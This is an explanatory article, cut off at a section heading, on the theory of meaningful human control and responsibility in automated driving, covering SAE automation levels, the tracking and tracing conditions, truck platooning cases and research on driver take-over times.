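# Meaningful human control in automated driving: tracing control and responsibility through driver, vehicle and road

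## Automated driving, human control and the responsibility gap

Automated driving uses sensors, software and actuators to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. When an automated vehicle injures someone, the person in the driver's seat may have done very little of the driving, and the people who did most to shape its movement, such as its engineers or the officials who wrote the traffic rules, may have been elsewhere. Meaningful human control is a theory of when people stay responsible for what an automated system does, even if none of them is operating it directly. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have developed the theory for road traffic.

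### The driving task and the levels of automation

In 1985 the psychologist J. A. Michon named three kinds of effort in driving, which he called strategic (planning the trip), tactical (manoeuvring in traffic) and operational (split-second steering, braking and accelerating). Suppose a woman drives across town to fetch her son. At the strategic level, she decides to take the car rather than the bus, leave at half past four and use the ring road. At the tactical level, she overtakes a van, slows down for the rain and moves over for her exit. At the operational level, she makes small steering corrections throughout the trip and brakes for a dog before she has had time to think.

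Michon's division underlies SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for the field. Its "dynamic driving task" covers tactical and operational work, including watching the road and responding to events, but not strategic choices. The standard sorts automation into six levels according to which parts of the task the driver and the system each perform.

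| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Acting when the automation cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Automation does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | Automation | Automation | Person in the seat or a remote user, on request |
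| 4, high | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| 5, full | Automation, wherever a person could drive | Automation | Automation |

The most important boundary for responsibility is between levels 2 and 3. In a public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International tells users of level 1 and 2 features "You are driving", even when their feet are off the pedals. From level 3 upwards, the automation, called an automated driving system (ADS), performs the whole driving task within its limits.

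At level 3, the person in the seat need not watch the road, but must respond when the ADS issues a request to take over and must also notice an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this person to someone who hears a fire alarm without having been listening for it. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then the person is expected to drive. At level 4, the person has no such duty. If a passenger sleeps through an alert, the ADS brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

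Automation levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. Each feature below level 5 also has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. An ODD might be limited to slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings. A high level with a narrow ODD can be easier to build than a lower level with a wide one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Because a feature depends on the conditions in its ODD, people other than the driver and the manufacturer can also affect the driving. If a level 3 feature needs visible lane lines and a road authority lets the paint wear away, the authority has helped cause a take-over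 request, though it will never learn of it.

In late 2026, the automation on public roads is mostly of two kinds. Private cars have level 2 systems, such as the hands-free motorway systems of General Motors and Ford, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which needs a driver to watch the road despite its name. Driverless taxis operate at level 4 in selected cities. Waymo became the first company to offer such rides to the public in 2020, and General Motors' rival service, Cruise, closed in 2024. Level 3 has fared poorly. Mercedes-Benz sold a feature that drove in motorway traffic jams at up to 64 km/h, but withdrew it in January 2026 in favour of a forthcoming level 2 system. As of late 2025, no system had reached level 5. The person in the driver's seat of a typical private car therefore still counts as the driver, while nobody on board a driverless taxi does.

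### Why a person in the loop is not enough

The levels describe the roles that a manufacturer has assigned, and SAE International acknowledges that people do not always fill them. Under its standard, someone who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving still counts as the user who is ready to take over. SAE International also avoids saying that a driver or a system "has control", because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by the word.

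A common answer to worries about automation is to keep a human "in the loop", able to step in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give several reasons why this is a poor test of control. A person can be present and able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter morally. She may lack the information or the options to act sensibly, like an operator whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on. Or she may have the means to act but misjudge what the machine can do, or be in no psychological state to respond in time.

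Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe an imaginary car that has most of these problems at once. It can complete a whole trip unaided, and its maker advertises this. The driver must still supervise constantly but need not hold the wheel, and the car cannot check whether the driver is awake. When it needs help, it flashes a message and sounds an alarm. The researchers call the car "conditionally automated", SAE International's name for level 3, but constant supervision is a feature of level 2. If specialists can confuse the two levels, buyers probably will too. A driver in this car could have both hands on the wheel and still be unable to do anything useful in the second and a half after the alarm. An engineer who has never sat in the car decided, perhaps years earlier, which objects the software would recognise and how much warning the driver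 would get.

A person in that driver's position may take the blame anyway. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which people absorb the blame, and possibly the legal liability, for something they could not control.

The opposite danger is that nobody can fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn make such cases unavoidable. A person must control a machine to be responsible for what it does, but a machine that changes its own rules in use can act in ways its manufacturer and operator cannot predict. Neither can then fairly be held responsible for the result. Matthias thought society would have to live with this gap because giving up the machines was unrealistic.

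Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The programmer could not have foreseen that particular hole, but responsibility may not require so much foresight. A manufacturer may know that mistakes of a certain kind will happen without being able to predict any single one. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a maker of learning lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. The Delft theory starts from a weaker requirement than predicting each mistake, namely that somebody understands what the system can and cannot do.

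### From weapons to vehicles

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign organisation Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks. The principle was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments and scholars found this easy to support, perhaps partly because nobody had said in any detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that without a theory of such control, lawmakers could not know what to require or engineers what to build.

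Their article offers a theory of meaningful human control. They took a philosophical account of when a person is responsible for her own actions and extended it to actions carried out through many people and machines. Most of the article is about weapons, but they intended the theory for other systems from the start, and they end with automated driving as their first civilian example. They state two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

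A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour is demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the outcome. This means that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. Good results are not sufficient evidence of tracking, since a system can produce them by responding to something irrelevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

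The reasons can be those of designers, legislators or anyone else with a legitimate say, not only those of the person in the seat. For cars, the two philosophers put the traffic rules first, ahead of an individual driver's own interpretation of them. The reasons also do not have to be good ones. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

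Tracing concerns the people. The everyday model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash but was capable of it when he chose to drink, so that his responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to the whole history of a system. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy it there must be at least one human being who meets both parts of the condition:

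- (a) she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have;
- (b) she understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately hold her to account for those effects, given her role.

The same person has to satisfy both (a) and (b), so the condition fails if one person has the knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility.

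### A car that does not brake

Suppose a car with level 2 automation is following a lorry on a motorway. The lorry changes lanes and reveals a broken-down van. The automation does not brake, the driver looks up too late, and the car hits the van.

Whether the car met the tracking condition depends on which human reason was relevant, and no measurement of the car will settle that, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. The driver, the designers and the legislators all want cars to stop for obstacles, and this one carried on as it would have on an empty road, which suggests that it failed the condition. But suppose the designers had deliberately set the software to disregard stationary objects at high speed, because an earlier version kept braking hard for road signs. Then the car's behaviour responded to a human reason, and a respectable one, since needless hard braking causes crashes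 too. People can agree on the condition and still disagree about a case, because they disagree about which norms the system ought to follow.

Tracing requires looking at what each person knew. An engineer at the manufacturer knows that the software misses stationary vehicles, but she assumes that the driver is watching, and it does not occur to her that she would be responsible for a crash. The driver knows from the manual that he is responsible, but after a year without incident he believes that the car will brake for anything. The engineer satisfies only (a) and the driver only (b), so nobody satisfies both. The 2018 article describes the same pattern in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, who take on those decisions but overestimate the weapon. The article calls the result a responsibility gap.

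One could object that the driver was "in a position to understand" the limitation because the manual mentioned it. A broad reading of that phrase would let a manufacturer satisfy the tracing condition by printing a warning. This does not seem to be the intended reading, since the paper insists elsewhere that a duty on paper is not enough when commanders lack the training to understand what they are using, or do not feel responsible for the outcome. It leaves open how much effort a driver can reasonably be expected to make.

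If the example also includes a safety manager who knows about the fault, approves the software for release and accepts that injured people may rightly blame her, the tracing condition is met, but the car still hits the van. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that tracing can help prevent crashes as well as identify someone to blame afterwards, because a person who knows the danger and knows she will answer for it has both the means and the motive to prevent the crash. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave in organisations, which a philosophical article cannot show to be true.

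From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft tried to make the two conditions, tracking and tracing, usable by designers and policymakers working on road traffic. In their synthesis, Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree, which several people can hold at once and to different extents. The 2018 article had called both conditions necessary, and they write as though meeting both were also enough. The original theory had not specified who the relevant people are, so the team had to divide driving into its components and identify the people behind each one.

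## The components of the driving system and the people behind them

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, supplied the division that the Delft team needed. They broke driving down into core components and grouped these under four headings: vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, then used the same headings to model an automated car on a city street. Their components include:

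- for the driver, the person's state (stressed or distracted, for instance), perception and decision-making, which covers goals, plans and moral understanding;
- for the vehicle, the cameras and radar, information from other vehicles, the pedals and steering wheel, and the driving automation;
- for the infrastructure, the shape of the road, the layout of junctions, traffic lights and the detectors that sense passing vehicles;
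- for the environment, outside conditions such as the weather.

According to Calvert and colleagues, analysts can trace meaningful human control through the system once they have identified the components and the chain of control, a sequence of steps in which each leads to the next. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In the short, physical one, a driver turns the steering wheel, which moves a shaft and a rack, and these change the angle of the front wheels. The other begins long before the trip, when engineers design a car to obey a passenger's command to drive to a particular place.

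Suppose an investigator applies the list to the car from the earlier example, which hit a broken-down van. She starts from the brakes, which did not engage, and works back to the software that never triggered them, the sensors that supplied its data and the driver who looked up too late. She can then ask who made the decisions behind each component. One engineer chose the radar, another decided which objects the software should disregard, a manager approved the release, and somebody wrote the manual from which the driver learned what to expect. Without the list, she might well have stopped at the driver, the only one of these people who was in the car. The components are also useful before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and colleagues used them to work out what tasks each person in the system has and what skills those tasks require.

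### Ordering reasons by their distance from the action

A list of parts does not settle whose reasons the vehicle should respond to, or how different people's reasons relate. To address these questions, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed a proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake is at the proximal end, her plan to drive home is further away, and the traffic laws and the values of her society are at the distal end.

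Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels already form a scale of this kind, but the two philosophers thought it set too low a standard for control. By that standard, a car could count as under its owner's control because it went where she asked, even if she had no idea how it would get there. Software can also operate at any of the levels as easily as a person can, but only a person can be responsible for the result. The levels also stop at the driver's own plans, so they leave out the people who write the rules.

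To extend the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. Michael Bratman had distinguished present intentions from plans, which coordinate a person's later actions with each other and with other people's. Joseph Raz had argued that rules and norms are reasons too, since they structure plans much as plans structure intentions. Donald Davidson had described an "accordion effect", in which a single action has many correct explanations, some narrow and some broad. For example, a car turns right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she wants an early night before an important day at work.

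How distal a reason is depends on time and complexity. People usually form distal reasons earlier, and a distal reason tends to contain simpler ones. The plan to drive home, for example, breaks down into roads, turns and changes of speed. The person with the plan need not have thought about these details. A bus passenger can plan to arrive by nine without forming any intention about the route or the speed. Only the order of the reasons matters, not the number of seconds between them and the action. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars may wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but her intention to avoid a crater is still more proximal than the plan for the mission.

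Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from the scale that more automation could increase meaningful human control over a level 2 car, provided that the automation responds to the right reasons. Such a car already responds very well to its driver's proximal intentions, since it slows when she presses the brake and turns when she turns the wheel. In an old car without automation, they write, that would be enough. But a driver who has handed over the steering still wants to arrive alive, and the car may fail to respond to that more distal reason. They cite a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot (the company's level 2 feature) did not detect a lorry crossing its path. The car also had no way of recognising that the driver was unable to step in and of slowing to a stop by itself.

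They also sketch how an engineer might use the scale, with two rules for an imaginary car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

In the first story, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. A wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her car overrides her and steers around it, because her intention to carry straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the second story, her neighbour reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He is tired and does not want to stop, so when the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, stops at the roadside, and instructs him to put on his safety vest and help. His legal duty to rescue takes priority because it is more distal than his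 plan to go home.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend building the neighbour's car. They note that different rules could favour individual freedom by giving some proximal reasons priority over distal ones, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

The two rules are also hard to apply when distal reasons conflict. Suppose a driver crosses a solid white line to avoid a child. Rule 1 excludes her intention because it conflicts with traffic law. It also excludes the law, because obeying it here conflicts with the still more distal value of protecting life. Only that value remains, and an engineer cannot derive a steering angle from it alone, so somebody has to decide in advance what protecting life requires when a child runs into the road.

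A more practical objection is that a car would need to understand reasons to notice when two of them conflict, which may be beyond the technology. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the wider driving system has to respond to reasons, and the car is only one part of it. People elsewhere in the system can recognise some of the reasons, and designers can build reasons into the technology beforehand. This reply depends on a good account of where people build the reasons in.

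### Adding the vehicle and the road

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) present an integrated system proximity framework in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*. The framework keeps the proximity scale for humans and adds one layer for the vehicle and another for the infrastructure. In each layer, they distinguish reasons from "system control components", the people or parts through which control passes.

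The chapter's case for including the road draws partly on driverless metros, of which there were 64 in 42 cities in 2018. It reports no major accident, injury or death caused primarily by a failure of the automation, though it adds that systematic data are limited. Much of this safety comes from separate tracks, platform doors and staffed control rooms, which an analysis of only the train and its passengers would miss.

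The table sets out the framework's three layers, with some of the technical labels in plainer words.

| Layer | Distal reasons | Proximal reasons | Distal control components | Proximal control components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Values, norms and plans | Immediate intentions | Society, policymakers and designers | Drivers and passengers |
| Vehicle | ODD and vehicle legislation | What the control software optimises, and the limits on it | Driving automation; messages from other vehicles and the roadside | Driver assistance features; displays and controls |
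| Infrastructure | Road design, the physical state of the road, and ratings of its support for automation | What traffic control systems optimise, and the limits on them | Traffic management centres; networks that send information to vehicles | Traffic signals, signs and road markings |

Only the components in the first row are agents, meaning beings who act for their own reasons and can answer for what they do. The chapter is not quite consistent on this. It first defines an agent as anything with the capacity to act and gives an automated vehicle as an example. When it presents the framework, however, it states that the parts of vehicles and infrastructure are not agents, and for that reason it relabels the row from "human agents" to "system control components". The reasons in the two lower rows all come from people. The setting of a speed limiter, for example, reflects somebody's view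 of how fast vehicles should go.

In *Automated Vehicles*, a shorter version of the chapter for industry and government, Calvert, Johnsen and George trace one reason through the layers. Most people hold that a driver should not injure others. If the sensors on a certain model work badly in dim light, driving it at dusk conflicts with that reason. The designers can respond by restricting the ODD to daylight, and legislators can prohibit anyone from using the automation outside its ODD. The designers of the control software must then work within both limits, so the car will not drive itself at dusk. The reason has then passed from a widely shared value through a design document and a statute into code.

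The car's behaviour then tracks the reason. Control is traceable if somebody along the path knew about the sensors' weakness and their own responsibility for it. The framework also allows for change, since designers can update the software after a crash or add a safety margin.

The white paper recommends that manufacturers, road authorities and regulators fill in the layers together for existing vehicles. They would write down which human reasons matter, which of these appear in law, which are built into the software, and who the designers and supervisors are. They would then work through imagined failures and ask who would be morally responsible for each. A reason that appears in legislation but in no control system would show up as a gap. Finding such gaps is probably the most practical use of the framework, because an empty cell is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a long safety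 report.

### Who controls a truck platoon

An earlier Delft paper, *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018), shows how much the difference between proximal and distal reasons can matter. It considers trucks that travel in a close line to reduce air resistance and save fuel. The lead truck transmits its speed and acceleration by radio, and the trucks behind react almost at once. The systems of the time reached at most level 2, so every driver had to stay alert.

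A driver who wants to join a platoon approaches the last truck and sends a request. When the lead driver accepts, the automation takes over the joining truck's steering and speed and closes the gap to 0.3 seconds, which at 80 km/h is less than seven metres. The joining driver may let go of the wheel and pedals but must keep monitoring. The trailer ahead blocks almost his whole view, so he has little to monitor, and 0.3 seconds is too short for a person to react. According to studies the paper cites, drivers can need more than 30 seconds to prepare to take over and up to 20 seconds to regain a full grasp of the traffic around them. Calvert and colleagues conclude that avoiding a sudden hazard should be the lead driver's job, because he can see it.

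In a story in which nobody is hurt, John is leading a platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and decides to take the next one, but tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face. A few of the drivers behind him notice that the platoon is passing the exit, grab their steering wheels and leave the motorway. The rest notice nothing, follow John and end up stuck in a provincial town. Mr. Bos, who runs the company, fires every driver who failed to reach the port on time, because he thinks they all had working steering wheels and only had to turn them.

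The paper finds that John alone was in meaningful control. The trucks responded to his proximal intention to drive straight on and to his distal plan to avoid the exit, so the platoon tracked his reasons. He also met the tracing condition, because he knew that the other trucks would follow his, which was the one fact about the system that mattered here, and that as leader he would be held responsible for the route.

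The drivers who stayed in the platoon also had a plan, which was to reach Rotterdam by the proper exit. Their trucks would have responded to a turn of the wheel but could not respond to that plan, because the designers had designed the platoon to follow the leader's route. The paper argues that, so far as responsibility requires control, these drivers may not be fully responsible for where they went.

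More surprisingly, the paper reaches the same conclusion about the drivers who took the exit. Calvert and colleagues call them lucky, since their trucks did what they wanted on this occasion only because they happened to notice the exit in time. If they had been looking elsewhere, the same trucks would have carried them past it, as happened to the other drivers.

This argument also seems to count against a driver's control in a lorry with no automation. He too will miss his exit if he stops paying attention, and nothing in the lorry except him responds to his plan. Yet *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) names the driver as the person who can have meaningful control at level 0. The difference must lie in how platooning affects the driver. In an ordinary lorry he has to watch the road because he has to steer, and his plan reaches the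 wheels through his hands, whereas in a platoon his lorry keeps going without him and follows another person's plan. That is a good reason to think he has less control, but it depends on facts about human attention as well as on what the lorry responds to.

It also seems harsh to deny meaningful control to someone who steered a truck exactly where he meant it to go. The paper partly allows for this, since it treats both conditions as matters of degree and says at one point that these drivers lacked "complete" control. It is much easier to defend the claim that they had less control than John than the claim that they had no meaningful control.

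The story compares only the drivers. Mr. Bos presumably chose to run platoons, and he expected his staff to supervise trucks whose route they could not set. The designers decided that one driver's plan would override all the others. The later three-layer framework would include the designers among the human components, but it is less obvious where an employer belongs. Even John's control is partly an assumption, because the paper supposes that he understands the platoon well enough. It says elsewhere that a real lead driver could not properly control the platoon without constant information about the trucks behind him and the state of their drivers.

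As a remedy, Calvert and colleagues suggest that each truck should follow the leader only while the leader's route is compatible with its own driver's destination. The trucks behind John would then have taken the exit by themselves. More generally, Calvert and colleagues recommend that every part of the system respond to as many relevant reasons as possible. This works well when the reasons agree, but they can conflict. If Mr. Bos had programmed the signposted exit into every truck, John's truck would have had two relevant reasons to respond to, John's and his employer's. Responding to as many reasons as possible would not have determined which way it turned.

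### What a list of components leaves open

Systems with the same components can divide control very differently. Calvert and colleagues, in their later work on platoons, describe two types defined by the platooning project ENSEMBLE. In "supported" platooning, a following driver still steers, watches the surroundings and has to act if the system fails. In "autonomous" platooning, the system does all of this and brings the truck to a safe stopping place, such as a fuel station, if something goes wrong. Because the components of the two platoons could be almost identical, with the same drivers, trucks and radio links, an investigator would also need to know which type was in use at the moment of a crash.

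The placements on the proximity scale are uncertain too. In their chapter on the integrated framework, Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are "open to discussion" and say that a component's exact position is not critical. The framework treats the driving automation as distal because its designers program almost all of it in advance, but a few pages later, a diagram of how control works in operation treats it as proximal, alongside the driver. Both descriptions make sense, since people programmed the automation long ago but it acts on the brakes now. "Distal" and "proximal" are used here to describe both when people supplied the reasons and when the component acts. The physical state of the road is a similar case. The chapter places it at the distal level, but a worn lane marking affects a car at the moment the camera fails to detect it.

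These disagreements do little harm if the scale is used only to sort components. But if engineers use it to set priorities, moving a reason along the scale could change what the car does. The two rules for Lucy's car set priorities this way, with a more distal reason overriding a more proximal one.

The framework also does not identify individuals. The chapter defines "vehicle designers" as any party involved in designing the vehicle or any part of it, which for a modern car must include many people at many suppliers. Filling in the "designers" cell shows where to look for the one person the tracing condition requires, but there may be no such person.

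The table has no row for the environment, the fourth of the original core components. This is reasonable for the weather, since no person's reasons shape it, and the decision about whether a car may drive in fog appears under the ODD. Omitting other road users is harder to justify. Calvert and Mecacci counted cyclists as additional actors in the traffic environment, and a cyclist who swerves has reasons just as the driver does. Yet she doesn't clearly fit in any cell of the table, except perhaps as part of society.

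The most basic disagreement is over what counts as a reason. The platooning paper counts anything that can motivate and explain a person's behaviour, including John's fear of losing face. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues instead that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of an action, and that a design which tracks the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. On that view, a platoon that followed John's secret detour might not have been under meaningful human control. But if only normative reasons counted, it would be harder to explain why the commander in the original theory is to blame for his unlawful attack.

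Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave the choice of relevant people and reasons to society, and write that nobody can or should standardise it once and for all. Their theory also leaves open whether the people whose reasons the car tracks must be the ones who satisfy the tracing condition. For example, a driverless taxi might respond to its passenger's wish to reach the station while the only person who understands its limits is an engineer in another country. Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat each person's share of responsibility as a further question, which the two conditions do not settle.

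Finally, a chart of components, like the SAE levels, shows the roles people are assigned, which they may be unable to perform. In their article on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues list who could have meaningful control at each level of automation: the driver at level 0, the driver and the designer at levels 1 to 3, and the designer at levels 4 and 5. They call the list illustrative because it omits the reasons of society at large. They also assign monitoring at level 3 to the driver, whereas SAE International assigns it to the automation. They found that in three crashes from 2016 and 2018, the company had told the driver to stay attentive and be ready to intervene, but the driver did not intervene in time.

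## The driver: what a person in the seat can control

To do what the companies in those three crashes asked, a driver has to monitor the road and the automation, notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide whether to step in, and act. In an ordinary car these steps form one continuous activity, because a person who is steering is already looking ahead with her hands and feet in place. When the automation does most of the driving, they become separate tasks, and a driver can fail at any of them.

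### From watching to braking

In the earlier example, a level 2 car follows a lorry until the lorry changes lanes and reveals a broken-down van. Until then, the driver has only had to monitor. People monitor badly when almost nothing happens, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite research on this from as early as 1948. Long, undemanding automated driving also makes people sleepy. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) attributes this to "passive fatigue", which comes from having too little to do.

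The driver then has to notice the van unaided, because software that has not detected it cannot warn him. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent failure. Drivers may also discount the warnings that do sound. Suryana's Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), analyses interviews with 99 users of Tesla's level 2 systems. Some had received collision warnings when nothing was in the way, and some disregarded warnings they thought premature.

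Besides seeing the van, the driver has to understand what his car is about to do. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a Delft workshop with 11 invited experts from research, industry and government. They said that many drivers do not know what their vehicles can do, and that some do not even know which mode the vehicle is in.

If the driver does understand, he must decide whether to brake or trust the car to do it. The longer he waits to see whether it will, the less distance he has left to stop, but if he brakes whenever he is in doubt, the automation is of little use to him. One participant in the experiment by George and colleagues felt less responsible because he knew that he could intervene but that the car might also manage without him.

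Finally, the driver has to act, which depends on where their hands and feet are. Among the Tesla users, one usually kept his feet back from the pedals unless he distrusted the system or had many cars around him. Another held the wheel near the bottom so that his hands would catch a sudden swerve sooner. Even a prompt reaction may fail, and Suryana cites a 2023 study by Paula and colleagues in which 78% of drivers could not override "phantom braking", where a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there.

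All five steps bear on the tracing condition. The first half of that condition concerns understanding the system, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues take to include practical skill and physical and mental capacity. On their reading, a driver who knows exactly what his car will miss but cannot reach the brake in time only partly meets the condition.

### The skills that automation leaves unused

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to quantify how much of the driving each level of automation leaves to the person in the seat. They used Jens Rasmussen's 1983 distinction between three types of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as steering along a lane, needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour follows a learnt procedure, such as giving way at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what to do in an unfamiliar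 situation, such as a first skid.

They started with a European driver who had just passed the driving test. They took 128 skills from a European working group's standards for driving tests and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They found no existing list for knowledge-based behaviour, so they compiled 65 items from advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of these skills, rules and items each SAE level still requires, and how many new ones it adds.

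| Behaviour required of the driver | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 | 0–40 | 0–39 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 | 29–51 | 0–29 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 | 0 or more | Probably 0 |

At levels 1 and 2 the driver needs slightly fewer skills but more knowledge. He has to supervise the car, understand which tasks are his and which are the car's, and judge when he can safely do something else. The early systems take over tasks that people already do well, such as keeping a steady speed. Heikoop and colleagues would rather automate what people do badly, such as parking and reversing, though they admit that such tasks tend to be hard for engineers too.

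The largest mismatch comes at level 3. While a level 3 feature with a very wide ODD is driving, the person in the seat may need only 43 of the skills, mostly for jobs like checking the tyres before setting off. When it signals him to take over, he needs all 128 at once. Skills and rules he has not used for months may have faded, so he has to think through what he once did automatically, when he has least time to do so. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that relying on a person as the fallback "appears to be misplaced". They argue that meeting the tracing condition at higher levels requires transferring responsibility rather than control, and that designers or control-room operators may be better placed than the driver to take responsibility.

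The counts are imprecise. They give checking the oil the same weight as merging into traffic, the figures for levels 4 and 5 are guesses, and nobody had tested the framework on drivers. The counts also don't measure whether skills fade, which is an assumption from earlier research on automation. Fading matters much less when the ODD is narrow, because a person whose level 3 feature works only in motorway traffic jams still drives by hand for most of the week and keeps in practice. This is why the table gives a range as wide as 43 to 114. The warning therefore applies most to level 3 cars with a wide ODD, which nobody has yet sold.

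### How long a take-over takes

At level 3, researchers can time a driver's response from the moment the car issues a request to take over. The best-known figures come from Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), which studied non-emergency takeovers. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). Because a few drivers took far longer than the rest, Eriksson and Stanton urged researchers to report the full spread of times instead of an average.

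Later work reports shorter times on the whole, but they still vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

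At 100 km/h, the daytime limit on Dutch motorways, a car covers almost 28 metres every second. It travels 76 metres during the review's average take-over and would travel 714 metres during the slowest one that Eriksson and Stanton recorded.

Whether that is too far depends on how early the car issues its request. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a Delft simulator experiment in which the car drove at 100 km/h and issued its request seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before it would reach a collision ahead. If hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes 48 metres, so a driver who only brakes must start within about 5.3 seconds of the request. The average driver in the review would manage that easily. In 25.7 seconds, the car would travel half a kilometre beyond the obstacle's position,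 so a driver who took that long would regain control too late. However, Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no emergency to hurry them.

Giving everyone 25 seconds would require the car to identify the problem 700 metres ahead. That is feasible when a map shows that the ODD ends at the next exit, but hardly feasible when the problem is a crash around a bend.

Experiments of this kind probably overestimate how well drivers take over. Participants in the Delft study worked on a memory task while the car drove, but the request to take over came within 30 to 60 seconds, and each participant went through nine take-overs. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), also from the Delft simulator, used the same timing while varying the traffic and the secondary tasks. A person who expects a request within a minute is in a very different state from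 someone who has been reading for an hour. The study of smells and sounds came closer to ordinary use because it included 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, but it gave participants nothing else to do.

A take-over also does not end when the driver touches a control, because he still has to steady the car and restore a safe distance. Wang and Zhou studied 16,446 recordings of level 2 take-overs by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these cases they measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle in front if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after he had taken control.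 The driver therefore often takes over while the situation is still getting worse, though this does not show that taking over was a mistake, since the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have had time to work.

### Feeling in control and being in control

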